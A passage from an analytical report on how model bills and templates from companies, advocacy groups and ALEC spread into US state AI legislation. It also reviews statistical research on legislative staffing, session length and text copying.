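A bill that copied nine sentences of a template counts the same as one that copied none. So does a bill that took only a few definitions, or one that kept all the duties but reworded them. Using a ten-sentence threshold for all three templates is simple, but it makes a long template easier to match, since ten sentences are a smaller part of it.

The way the researchers prepared the texts could also hide copying. They cut the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words down to the opening and the passages around AI keywords. This left an average of 23 percent of each long bill, and the software could not match copied sentences in the rest. They also used only the latest version of each bill, so the counts might miss a bill that began as a close copy but lost most of the copied text in committee, which is the kind of case that shows what happens to safety provisions.

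Comparing two texts sentence by sentence gives more information than the counts. Pham and colleagues did this for the Lawyers' Committee template and the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2024. The template was the bill's explicit foundation, according to the researchers' own summary, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), so the comparison was a useful check on the method. The sentences matched in nearly the same order throughout, with one large break where the bill omitted the template's whole title on data security. The table of matches only counts the bill as one of the five from Congress. The ACLU, one of the study's two sponsors, endorsed the bill and so has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison from the published texts.

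#### What the dates show

Several matching bills may be older than the templates they match. The Lawyers' Committee released its text in December 2023, but four matching bills date from that year. Workday's draft became public in March 2024, but three matching bills date from 2023. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Workday had shared the draft privately with legislators or the 2023 bills had influenced it. ALEC finished its template in August 2024, after most legislatures had adjourned, so its two matches from 2024 may also have come first. A match is evidence of a shared source, but it does not show that the template was that source.

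The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches from five to one. That is possible, but the 2025 figure covers less than four months, and a few sponsors could account for the whole change.

#### What the choice of templates leaves out

The study searched only for bills that resembled one of three template texts and did not look for borrowing between states. For example, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third part of what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set of laws. The study ended before 2026, and its search was not designed to detect that kind of connection.

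The comparison included no template specifically for the largest group in the sample, 542 bills on synthetic content and generative AI, or for chatbot bills. Chatbot bills became much more common after the data ended, and Brennen counts more than 100 on companion chatbots in 2026. The study therefore gives a minimum for copying from three particular texts, but doesn't estimate copying across AI bills overall.

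### Copying between states and within them

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper on the programme of the Midwest Political Science Association's April 2026 meeting, analysed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying across states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Only a short overview of the paper is publicly available. The overview does not name a similarity measure or give a cut-off for "rare", so readers cannot tell whether Pham and colleagues' matches would count as copying under the paper's method.

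The paper may come from the same research as Kim's 2025 dissertation, since the years and the number of bills match. Kim describes four patterns of similarity:

- sponsors reintroduce a bill in the same state in a later session
- near-identical bills appear in the same state during one session
- bills in different states use similar rhetoric
- a bill in one state reuses text from an earlier session in another state

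The last pattern would most clearly suggest diffusion, because the later state had time to see the earlier text. Kim found only limited reuse of this kind and interprets it as cautious or selective diffusion.

Bills from the same state can share text for ordinary reasons, such as a sponsor refiling a dead bill or the two chambers taking up identical bills. Linder and colleagues' tests excluded pairs of bills from the same state. A study that included such pairs could report a lot of text reuse even if no state had borrowed from another.

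The finding about definitions fits with the influence of Colorado's definitions on other states' bills. It also fits with the low match counts in the ACLU and Brown study, since a bill that borrowed three or four definitions would fall well short of ten matching sentences. Copying even a short definition can have large effects. If a state copies one that covers only systems with a "substantial" role in a decision, companies may be able to avoid the state's testing duties by giving a person the final say, even if the state wrote those duties itself.

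### More copying in school guidance

State education departments have copied text more openly. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, published in November 2026, compared the departments' AI guidance for schools with a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative. Wyoming used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

The researchers counted identical ten-word phrases to measure the overlap and found 6,239. These phrases overlap, so a copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, and the number of copied passages is much smaller than 6,239. The researchers also represented the meaning of each sentence numerically and compared these representations by cosine similarity. They found 88 shared sentences that scored at least 0.98, which is close to verbatim. These scores are not comparable to those in the worked example, which applies the same cosine formula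 to word counts instead of meanings.

The departments took less from one another. They cited other states' work 61 times but acknowledged taking something specific in only eight of those citations. Wisconsin, for example, noted that it had "borrowed from" Washington. The rest were footnotes, reference-list entries and suggestions for further reading. States in the same region were no more likely to cite the same sources than states in different regions.

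The contrast with AI bills is suggestive, but it may partly reflect different ways of measuring shared text. A document could share dozens of ten-word phrases with a template and still not have ten matching sentences. Guidance is also not binding, and an education department can publish it without a vote, so there are fewer points at which someone might object to the wording. A bill has to get past legislative drafters, committees and lobbyists, any of whom may change it. Even if the sponsor starts with a complete template, the bill may end up too different for the software to detect the match.

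## Who writes the model bills

Software can detect sentences that a bill shares with a template, but establishing who gave the text to whom requires documents, testimony and interviews. Most of that research and reporting has covered policies other than AI. For AI bills, the evidence comes from one confidential draft that a reporter obtained, publications by the suppliers of the templates, and successive versions of the bills.

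### What studies of other policies found

Much of the early research looked at ALEC, the network of conservative legislators and businesses. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), matched ALEC's templates to state legislation and found that conservative legislators with little staff or time to develop their own policy relied on the templates most. Kristin Garrett and Joshua Jansa, in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks* (2015), compared state laws on self-defence and abortion insurance with one another and with interest groups' templates. In both policy areas, the templates were central to the network of similar texts, so some states that seemed to be copying one another were probably drawing on the same group's template.

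In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much larger investigation. Their software compared nearly a million bills and found at least 10,000, introduced over eight years, that were copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law. A year later, Timothy Callaghan, Andrew Karch and Mary Kroeger studied templates for state bills on the Affordable Care Act, school standards and gun rights, and found that wholesale copying was uncommon. *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies* (LaCombe, Audero and Spicka, 2025) found extensive borrowing in bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy.

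These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies counted different things. The ten thousand bills are only about 1 percent of those the newspapers searched. Garrett and Jansa, like LaCombe and colleagues, chose policies with identifiable templates, which makes copying easier to find.

Callaghan, Karch and Kroeger looked for bills that copied an entire template. A bill that takes two sections from a template and rewrites the rest can count as borrowing in one study but not in another. The supplier's role also varies by policy. LaCombe and colleagues found that interest groups were more central to the spread of bans on gender-affirming care, and that states borrowed most from others with similar party control, ideology and legislative professionalism.

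### Workday and the "controlling factor" test

The best-documented supplier of AI bills is Workday, which sells human resources software, including AI hiring tools. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, published in early 2024, describes a draft bill marked confidential that a reporter obtained. Bills introduced in January and February 2024 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington closely resembled central parts of the draft.

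The text reached legislators in several ways. Connecticut senator James Maroney said that Workday executives sent him the draft and that he considered its ideas. Washington representative Clyde Shavers worked with Workday and other technology companies, and also spoke to a California legislator whose bill Workday had helped to shape. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. If that is true, the wording probably reached those states through legislators or other intermediaries, and lobbying records there would not show its origin. Lobbying did not always produce a bill. Workday's Chandler Morse testified in Maryland in October 2023, but no legislator there had introduced one when The Record published its story.

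The template requires companies to assess the impact of automated decision tools, but it lets them do so themselves, without an independent audit. It gives workers no right to sue. Its most disputed line limits the law to tools that a company has "specifically developed and marketed", or "specifically modified", to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision.

An employer might buy software that ranks 500 applicants and have a recruiter interview only the top 20. The software has largely determined who loses the chance of a job, but the employer can argue that the recruiter controlled the decision. A manager might also use a general-purpose chatbot to reject applicants. The chatbot could control the outcome and still fall outside the law, because nobody developed, marketed or modified it for that purpose. The test therefore depends heavily on how the seller designs and markets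 the software.

According to Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, an employer need not tell applicants about a tool it considers exempt. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, called the exemption "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI and remains accountable. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but without an outside check, a regulator would have to rely on the employer's account of how much the person decided.

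Estimates of how widely Workday's template has spread differ. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the Communications Workers of America, lists bills in at least 11 states. The union opposes the template, and its figure comes from a 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology. The list includes Colorado, although the guide also recommends Colorado's 2024 act as an example of pro-worker legislation. If both mentions refer to that act, a bill can share text with Workday's template and still contain duties that a union supports.

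Workday also could not control a bill once legislators began to amend it. The company endorsed California's AB 2930 after legislators removed a provision letting citizens sue, Fortune (2024) reported. It later changed its position to "support if amended" because of further changes to the bill, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*.

### Templates from civil rights, labour and consumer groups

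The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote the Online Civil Rights Act, a template that covers some of the same decisions as Workday's draft but imposes stronger duties. The federal AI Civil Rights Act, which follows the template closely, would prohibit discriminatory algorithms, require evaluations before and after deployment, and let individuals sue. Pham and colleagues found matches for both templates in Illinois, New York and Washington, so legislators in those states could choose between them.

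Labour groups have been slower to settle on a single model bill. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) instead calls for bias testing, access to audit results, human review of decisions and a union's right to evaluate the software independently. It points members to a list of clauses they can choose from, written by an affiliate committee of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and to drafts in progress at the UC Berkeley Labor Center and Consumer Reports. Consumer Reports intended its version to improve on Colorado's act.

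Public Citizen's *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* takes a narrower approach, with separate templates for different harms. The consumer advocacy group's templates cover sexual and election deepfakes, insurers' use of AI to deny health coverage, chatbots, chatbot toys and wearable surveillance devices. One chatbot template requires companies to tell consumers that they are dealing with a machine, while another aims to protect children from manipulative products. Public Citizen offers staff help in adapting the text to each state and tracks bills on the same subjects. Its trackers do not measure copying, because a bill on the same subject may not use Public Citizen's wording.

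The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit, has focused on making developers disclose more about their systems and training data. It supported California's AB 2013 of 2024, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. That support is weaker evidence that the coalition wrote the bill than a matching draft would be.

A trade group can also give legislatures a template by promoting a state law it prefers instead of drafting its own bill. Wham (2026), in *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, recommended Nebraska's law on behalf of a project of CCIA, a technology trade group.

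### ALEC's seven AI models

ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers seven model policies. Two target sexual deepfakes, one confirms that existing discrimination law applies whatever technology a company uses, and one prohibits taxes that single out AI. The Right to Compute Act limits government restrictions on computing, and a resolution favours existing law over new AI rules. The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act creates an advisory office and a regulatory sandbox. As the toolkit describes them, none would require a developer to test a model before release or report a serious incident.

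The sandbox uses agreements that reduce a company's regulatory burden for a set period, scope and number of users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that several state efforts appear to be influenced by this model. But ALEC credits Utah's SB 149 of 2024 as the model's inspiration, so the Utah bill that Pham and colleagues matched to the model may be a source of its text rather than a copy.

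ALEC says its legislative members submit its drafts. According to ALEC's *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*, ALEC posts a draft online, a task force debates it and votes, and legislators on the board give final approval. ALEC removes failed drafts from its website. But an advocacy group wrote the tax model, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025), and ALEC's public and private members voted to adopt it in July 2025. Like the sponsor of a bill, the legislator who submits a template may not have written it.

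### Frontier bills and independent verification

California's legislative analyses often name the outside organisations that sponsor a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The last two also backed its successor, SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. All four are advocacy organisations, and their role was public while legislators debated the bills. Advocates of AI regulation were preparing more model bills before the 2026 sessions, according to Pluribus News' *Outside groups prep AI regulation push amid tech, Trump opposition*.

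A different group of bills would have private experts check AI systems under state supervision. Their main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes money from philanthropists and none from corporations. Virginia's version began as the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), which would have worked as follows:

- An organisation applies to the state's information technology agency for a licence, naming the risks it intends to verify.
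- For each risk, it proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it and the steps developers must take to reach it.
- The agency grants a licence only if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate.
- The organisation monitors the systems it has verified and withdraws verification if a developer fails to correct problems.
- The agency revokes the licence if a verified system causes material harm of the kind the organisation was supposed to prevent.

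The bill made verification voluntary for developers. Its strength was in the conditions it placed on verifiers, including yearly reports that the agency would publish in redacted form.

None of that became law. In February 2026, a Senate committee considered a substitute, also numbered *House Bill No. 797*, that replaced the licensing system with a feasibility study. The final version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), gave the commission until November 1 to report. It must consider the risks, the available measurements, the cost and what other states have done. Fathom (2026) nevertheless called the result "landmark" legislation and described Virginia as the first state to advance the framework. The act passed 84–14 and 40–0, but because it only ordered a study, those votes don't show support for licensing.

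Connecticut went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed HB 5222. According to Fathom, the bill includes a pilot programme for up to five verification organisations. Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. Fathom compares the approach to financial auditing. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, which can make the auditors less strict, so a similar market for AI would depend on whether the state is willing to remove lax verifiers. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognise other states' verifications.

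### The lawmakers' own network

Legislators also exchange text directly. Maroney led a group of lawmakers from several states who worked to align their data privacy bills. He used the same approach for AI with the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, whose members had worked together since 2022, according to an open letter that IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, published in late 2024. The group also gave suppliers access to many sponsors at once. On March 1, 2024, for example, a Workday executive briefed the group on the company's approach.

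The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states by October 2024. The forum organised the meetings, and a bipartisan steering committee under Maroney chose the topics. Outside experts could attend open sessions, but other sessions were only for lawmakers and their staff.

In the open letter, 62 lawmakers from 32 states promised draft model bills by early January 2025 and said that a draft by some members did not imply endorsement by the rest. The signatories included sponsors of very different legislation: Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of Colorado's act on high-risk AI; Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI bill; and Daniel Zolnikov, who soon introduced a Montana bill to restrict regulation of computing. Members had access to shared drafts, but membership is poor evidence that they used them.

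The Future of Privacy Forum, which convened the group, withdrew on February 25, 2025, to protect its reputation for neutrality. Critics of state AI legislation had accused the forum of promoting European-style rules and pointed to its government grants. Jules Polonetsky, its chief executive, denied that the forum aimed to promote such rules or that the grants paid for the group, and said over 90 percent of the forum's funding came from the private sector. He also denied any role in a Texas AI bill, whose sponsor had worked with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation.

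In April, Maroney said the group was "on pause" but would continue with a new convener, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*. By then, Senator Ted Cruz was investigating whether the forum had used federal money to promote state AI laws. Maroney said the forum had provided only administrative support.

### One clause from Montana to New Hampshire and Ohio

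Zolnikov's bill shows how a safety provision can shrink before a template's author sees it. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) created a "right to compute". It let government restrict the lawful use of computing only where the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test similar to the one courts use for fundamental rights. But it also required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan.

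Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed this duty. As signed by the governor on April 16, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) requires operators only to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system. They must consider a recognised framework, but the act sets no deadline for writing the policy and does not require them to test it.

| Version | Duty on operators of AI-controlled infrastructure |
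|---|---|
| Montana, as introduced | Be able to disable the AI and restore human control; review and test a risk policy every year |
| Montana, as enacted | Develop a reasonable risk policy after deployment, for "critical" AI only |
| ALEC's model | None |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | None |
| Ohio HB 392, as reported from committee | Adopt a risk policy that conforms to a recognised framework, before deployment or within a reasonable period after it |

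The amendment also limited the duty to "critical" AI, meaning systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". That wording and the long list of exemptions closely resemble those in the high-risk bills, which use them for decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Montana's act does not define a consequential decision, so an operator could argue that software balancing an electricity grid does not make one and that the duty does not apply.

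ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* dropped the duty and mentions it only in its list of compelling interests, which includes ensuring that an AI-controlled facility "develops a risk management policy". A state could cite that interest to defend a future rule, but the model bill does not create one. The section numbering confirms that the text came from Montana's act. The short title refers to sections 1 through 9, but several clauses still refer to sections 1 through 7, as Montana's act does.

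The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) follows ALEC's version. It adds privacy to the rights involved and rewrites some sentences, but it has the same list of interests and no infrastructure duty. Supporters' descriptions could make the lack of a duty easy to miss. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, told legislators that the bill's compelling interests included safety in AI-controlled infrastructure. This was accurate, but those interests only describe what government could try to justify and require nothing of operators.

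The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 392* kept more of Montana's text. It required a risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure and did not limit the duty to consequential decisions. It also repeated Montana's mistaken reference to an ISO/IEC "4200" standard; the international standard for managing AI systems is 42001. Two drafters are unlikely to have made that mistake independently. Since ALEC's model does not mention the standard, Ohio's clause probably came from Montana's act or a closely related source.

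The original bill required the policy to conform to both the federal government's voluntary AI risk framework and an international or other recognised standard. The committee's version, the Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*, lets operators choose one. This is still stricter than Montana's instruction to "consider" a framework, but neither Ohio version restored the shutdown requirement.

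The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, refers legislators to both Montana's act and ALEC's model. A sponsor who starts from Montana's text gets a weak infrastructure duty, which ALEC's model lacks. The bills have had mixed success. New Hampshire's House approved HB 1124, but the Senate sent it to interim study on May 14, 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reported that Ohio's bill left committee in June and that an earlier Idaho bill failed in committee.

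### Expertise, uniformity and undisclosed authorship

Suppliers argue that legislators need their expertise. Workday lobbyist Jarrell Cook told Washington lawmakers that few people run for office "thinking about AI as often as we do". Groups with no products to sell also offer help. Public Citizen provides experts, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, offers free consulting, according to its *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026). A vendor knows how its software works, but it also benefits from a definition that excludes the software from regulation.

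The other defence is uniformity. Shavers told The Record that legislators should work together so that companies do not face conflicting rules. Shared text can reduce compliance costs, but that is not a reason to prefer Workday's template to the Lawyers' Committee's, because either would give companies a single set of rules if every state adopted it.

Critics object most strongly when the public cannot see who supplied a bill's text. A legislator reading one of the 2024 bills could not tell from its text that its definition of a covered tool resembled a confidential draft from a company that sells such tools. But secrecy varied by state. In California, the sponsor's press release quoted Morse saying that Workday was "pleased to have contributed" to the bill.

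New Hampshire's legislators had better information. On January 29, Morabito (2026), in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, told the House committee on ALEC's behalf that the bill built on principles from ALEC's model. The committee approved the bill 15–0 more than a month later. Any member could have compared the bill with the model and with Montana's act, and asked why the infrastructure duty was missing.

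## Staff, session length and copying: statistical studies of legislative capacity

Comparing New Hampshire's computing bill with Montana's act and ALEC's model would have taken a few hours, and New Hampshire's legislature has very little staff time. To test whether such legislatures copy more, political scientists have related the wording of state laws to each legislature's staff, time in session and pay. Their main studies use laws from 1982 to 2014, none of them about AI.

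### Measuring a legislature's capacity

Most of this research relies on an index of legislative professionalism that the political scientist Peverill Squire introduced in 1992. It compares each state legislature with Congress and averages three ratios:

index = (pay ÷ Congress's pay + staff ÷ Congress's staff + days in session ÷ Congress's days) ÷ 3

A legislature that matched Congress on every measure would score 1. In 2003 California scored 0.626 and New Hampshire 0.027. *The Consequences of Legislative Professionalism in U.S. State Legislatures* notes that "professionalism" here refers to capacity, not competence or skill.

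Averaging can hide large differences. Bowen and Greene (2014), in *Should We Measure Professionalism with an Index?*, give figures for several states in 2003–04, including two with almost the same score:

| | Florida | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Squire index | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Total staff | 1,803 | 682 |
| Spending per legislator, excluding salaries | $2.15 million | $513,000 |
| Days in session over two years | 124 | 253 |

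Florida's legislators had far more help checking a borrowed bill, while Arizona's had twice as long to check it. Across all states from 1973 to 2010, the correlation between spending and session length was only 0.49. Bowen and Greene conclude that the index captures the broad difference between citizen and professional legislatures, but that researchers should test its components separately when they have reason to think only one matters.

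Their own dataset replaces the number of staff with all legislative spending other than members' salaries, because staff counts exist only for certain years. The two measures correlate closely (0.88), but the spending figure also includes other operating costs, so the copying studies' term for it, "staff expenditures", is slightly imprecise.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) uses a simpler grouping, sorting legislatures into three groups from most full-time to most part-time. An undated table on the website of the Washington Citizens' Commission on Salaries for Elected Officials lists an average of 1,340 staff for the ten most full-time legislatures, 479 for the middle group and 169 for the most part-time group. The first group includes California, New York and Illinois, the second includes Colorado, Connecticut and Texas, and the third includes Utah, Montana and New Hampshire.

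New Mexico, also in the third group, paid its legislators no salary and had about 168 permanent staff, or 1.5 per member, according to Common Cause (2022), an advocacy group that used data up to 2015. Still, 17 states spent less on staff per legislator. New Mexico's legislature met for about 70 days every two years.

### Separating the decision to adopt from the amount copied

Researchers can compare the text of a state's law with earlier laws only if the state passed one, and states that pass a policy differ from those that don't. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2018) accounts for this with a two-stage model that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. Its data are laid out as in event history analysis but cover 12 policies at once, with 5,263 rows and 384 adoptions.

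The adoption equation gives every row a score, and a state adopts when its score rises above zero:

adoption score = *a* + *b*₁ × (a bordering state has adopted) + *b*₂ × income + *b*₃ × ideology + … + *u*

The copying equation covers only the states that adopted:

similarity = *c* + *d*₁ × professionalism + *d*₂ × (a model bill exists) + *d*₃ × (years since the first adoption) + … + *e*

The terms *u* and *e* stand for unmeasured factors, and the two are probably related. For example, a local tragedy might push a state to pass a law that its politics and neighbours made unlikely, and also lead legislators to write their own provisions, making the text unusually original. An ordinary regression on passed laws alone could wrongly attribute that originality to the legislature's staffing.

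Heckman's model corrects for this by adding a term to the copying equation that measures how unlikely each adoption was. This term, the inverse Mills ratio, is about 2.1 for a state that had a 5 percent chance of adopting that year and about 0.8 for one that had a 50 percent chance. In the main model of Jansa and colleagues, each one-unit increase in the ratio lowered predicted similarity by 10.8 points out of 100. All else equal, the text from the state with the 5 percent chance would therefore score about 14 points lower than the other state's.

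The correction assumes that some factors in the adoption equation, such as ideology and bordering states, do not directly affect how much a state copies. This is doubtful, because Linder and colleagues compared 500,000 bills and found that, among the pairs with the most shared text, those with ideologically similar sponsors shared more. A conservative legislature may be both more likely to adopt another conservative state's law and more willing to keep its wording.

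### What the 12-policy study found

The 12 policies included stand-your-ground laws, school vouchers, anti-bullying rules and a ban on selling e-cigarettes to minors. Six had a model bill. The sources of these bills included ALEC, the Uniform Law Commission and companies with a direct interest in the subject. The tobacco company Reynolds American wrote an e-cigarette bill, and a bill on recycling electronics came from the computer maker Dell. These two bills are the closest parallels in the sample to Workday's template on hiring software.

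For each law, Jansa and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of its word counts to those of every earlier state's law, kept the highest score and multiplied it by 100. The average was 63. Laws from more professional legislatures had lower scores, and the model predicts a score 20.7 points lower in California than in New Hampshire. Leaving California out of the analysis led to the same conclusion.

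The size of the gap is less certain. The data did not fit the bell-curve assumption behind the standard Heckman model, so the researchers also used a "robust" version that relaxes it. In another check, they allowed for differences between policies in the average amount of copying. All three versions agree on the direction:

| Version of the model | Effect of one unit (0.1 on Squire's original scale) | Predicted gap between New Hampshire and California |
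|---|---|---|
| Main | −3.49 | 20.7 |
| Allowing for differences between policies | −2.97 | about 18 |
| Robust | −2.18 | about 13 |

Jansa and colleagues also tested pay, session length and staff spending one at a time and then together. Each figure below is the predicted change in similarity, in points out of 100:

| Increase over two years | Tested alone | Tested with the other two |
|---|---|---|
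| $1 million in staff spending per legislator | −4.8 | −3.9 |
| 30 days in session | −0.9 | No clear relation |
| $10,000 in legislators' pay | −0.7 | No clear relation |

The manuscript misstates the spending effects as 4.8 and 3.9 points for each extra $100,000. The table of descriptive statistics lists spending in units of $100,000, and the coefficient for one unit is −0.48. Spending ranged from $70,000 per legislator in New Hampshire to $5.52 million in California, a difference of 54.5 units. At 0.48 points per unit, this matches the 26.2-point difference that Jansa and colleagues report between the two states.

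Outside data support those two dollar figures. California's legislature spent $321.5 million in 2011 and New Hampshire's spent $15.1 million, according to NCSL figures reproduced by Ocean State Current (2013). Doubled to cover two years, that is about $5.4 million for each of California's 120 legislators and about $71,000 for each of New Hampshire's 424.

The correction changes what the finding means for a state considering more staff. An extra $100,000 for each of New Mexico's 112 legislators would cost about $11 million every two years, and the model predicts that similarity would fall by only half a point. A difference as large as the one between California and New Hampshire may matter a great deal, but an ordinary budget increase would have little effect.

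The evidence that staff matter more than time or pay is also weak. In both the robust model and the version that allowed for differences between policies, staff spending had a statistically significant effect when the researchers tested it alone, but not once they added pay and session length. Jansa and colleagues call the staffing result suggestive rather than conclusive. Legislatures that spend heavily on staff also tend to pay well and meet for longer, so the three effects are hard to separate with only 50 states.

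#### Model bills and professional legislatures

Laws on subjects with a model bill scored about nine or ten points higher than other laws. This comparison is between six policies and six others, so the gap partly reflects other differences between the two groups. Professionalism had a similar effect in both groups. Its coefficient, using Bowen and Greene's index (which has a different scale from Squire's), was −2.09 where a model bill existed and −2.36 where none did. Well-resourced legislatures therefore appear to rewrite outside groups' templates as well as other states' laws.

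Mary Kroeger found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC's model bills, according to LSE (2015), a research blog of the London School of Economics. This seems to conflict with the results from Jansa and colleagues, and with Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's earlier finding that legislators with little staff or time relied on model bills most. But Kroeger studied who introduces model bills, while Jansa and colleagues compared laws that had passed. An experienced member with good staff may introduce more bills of every kind, and a well-staffed committee may then change them.

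#### How the scoring affects the result

A state that adopted a policy first had no earlier law to match, so the researchers gave it a score of 0. These cases appear to have stayed in the copying equation, where the lowest score is 0. California was first on electronic waste, Massachusetts on apologies by doctors, and Wisconsin on both vouchers and discrimination against gay employees. All three have relatively professional legislatures. Two laws on the same subject always share some vocabulary, so even a later law written from scratch would score far above 0. The zeros may therefore exaggerate the gap in copying between professional and citizen legislatures.

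Later adopters have the opposite problem, because their laws are compared with more earlier ones. The fortieth state to pass a policy has up to 39 comparisons, and the highest of 39 similarity scores will usually exceed the highest of three even if the later state copied no more. The model includes each state's place in the order of adoption, which should remove much of this effect. Jansa and colleagues found that similarity rose by about 0.4 points with each place. They interpret the rise as states settling on common language, but part of it may come from the larger number of comparisons.

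The scores also miss some changes in substance. Oklahoma's stand-your-ground law scored 88 against Florida's, even though Oklahoma had extended the protection to people who use deadly force at work. Before comparing the laws, the researchers removed all numbers and common words such as "the" and "of". A frontier bill that raised its computing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, or gave developers 15 days instead of three to report an incident, would score the same as an unchanged copy if the numbers were written as digits. Standard lists of common words often include "not", so even the difference between "shall" and "shall not" could disappear.

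### Simple policies and complex ones

If thin staffing leads to copying, the effect should be greatest on complicated bills, which take the most work to rewrite. *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020) tested this on 18 policies that spread between 1983 and 2014. Hansen and Jansa expected well-resourced legislatures to copy less than others, and the gap to widen as policies grew more complex.

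States rewrote complex policies more than simple ones, and well-resourced legislatures rewrote more than the others on average. Thinly staffed legislatures copied more of the simple policies, but they rewrote the complex ones about as much as better-resourced legislatures did.

Hansen and Jansa take this as evidence that legislatures with limited resources still work to adapt complex policies. A part-time legislature may assign its few lawyers to the bills that need them and copy a two-page bill because it seems to need little fixing. A complex law also tends to name state agencies, courts and sections of the existing code, which a drafter has to change before the law makes sense in another state. Those changes would lower the similarity score even if nobody had reconsidered the policy.

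Lobbyists and advocates also draft amendments, and a long bill gives them more clauses to argue over. A legislature with two lawyers could pass a heavily rewritten bill in which companies wrote most of the changes. An amendment counts as reinvention in a similarity score whether it adds an audit requirement or deletes one.

There is some evidence that customising a law makes it work better. Joshua Jansa and a co-author found that copied policies were less successful than those that states had adapted, according to Route Fifty (2022), a news site for state and local officials. But Jansa also told the site that "adopting a copied policy is better than not adopting any policy". Copying may therefore still be worthwhile for a legislature that lacks the resources to write its own law.

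### Applying the results to AI bills

These studies suggest that states with little legislative staff will copy short AI bills, such as those requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and make more changes to long bills on high-risk or frontier AI. But there are several reasons to doubt that the pattern will hold unchanged for AI bills.

Readability is a poor measure of how hard an AI provision is to understand. Hansen and Jansa measured complexity from the text itself, and the best-known formula of this kind, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, uses only the length of sentences and words:

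reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A simplified version of Workday's test reads, "The law covers a tool only if it is the controlling factor in a decision." With 15 words and 22 syllables, it scores about 68, which is usually described as plain English. But a legislator would need to know how employers use ranking software to see how many tools the sentence leaves out. If legislatures assign staff only to bills that look difficult, a short definition like this could pass with little scrutiny.

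Both studies also cover only enacted laws. Most AI bills fail, and copying could be common among those. A sponsor's first draft may be much closer to its source than the version that becomes law. To test the role of staff properly, researchers would need to compare the introduced and enacted versions of each bill and see whether well-staffed committees changed more of the text.

For now, the AI laws allow few useful comparisons. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier bills, but all three are in NCSL's most full-time group, so they are little guide to how a thinly staffed legislature would handle the same text. Utah and Montana, in the most part-time group, run counter to the idea that small legislatures copy bills, since ALEC drew on a Utah bill for its model AI act and on Montana's act for its Right to Compute template. Either state may have had outside help writing its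 text, which a similarity score cannot detect.

The statistical studies of AI legislation examine whether legislative capacity is related to states introducing or passing bills, with conflicting results. They do not measure how much wording states borrow, so they do not settle whether capacity affects copying.

#### Expertise and AI drafting tools

The measures of capacity don't cover what staff know. A legislature with 500 employees may have none who has evaluated an AI model, while a smaller one may have a member who used to work in the industry. General staff can check whether a bill cites the right section of state law, but they would probably have to ask someone outside the legislature whether a testing requirement would catch a dangerous model. Many of the people who know the answer work for the companies that the bill would regulate. Extra staff might therefore reduce copying without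 reducing dependence on outside help.

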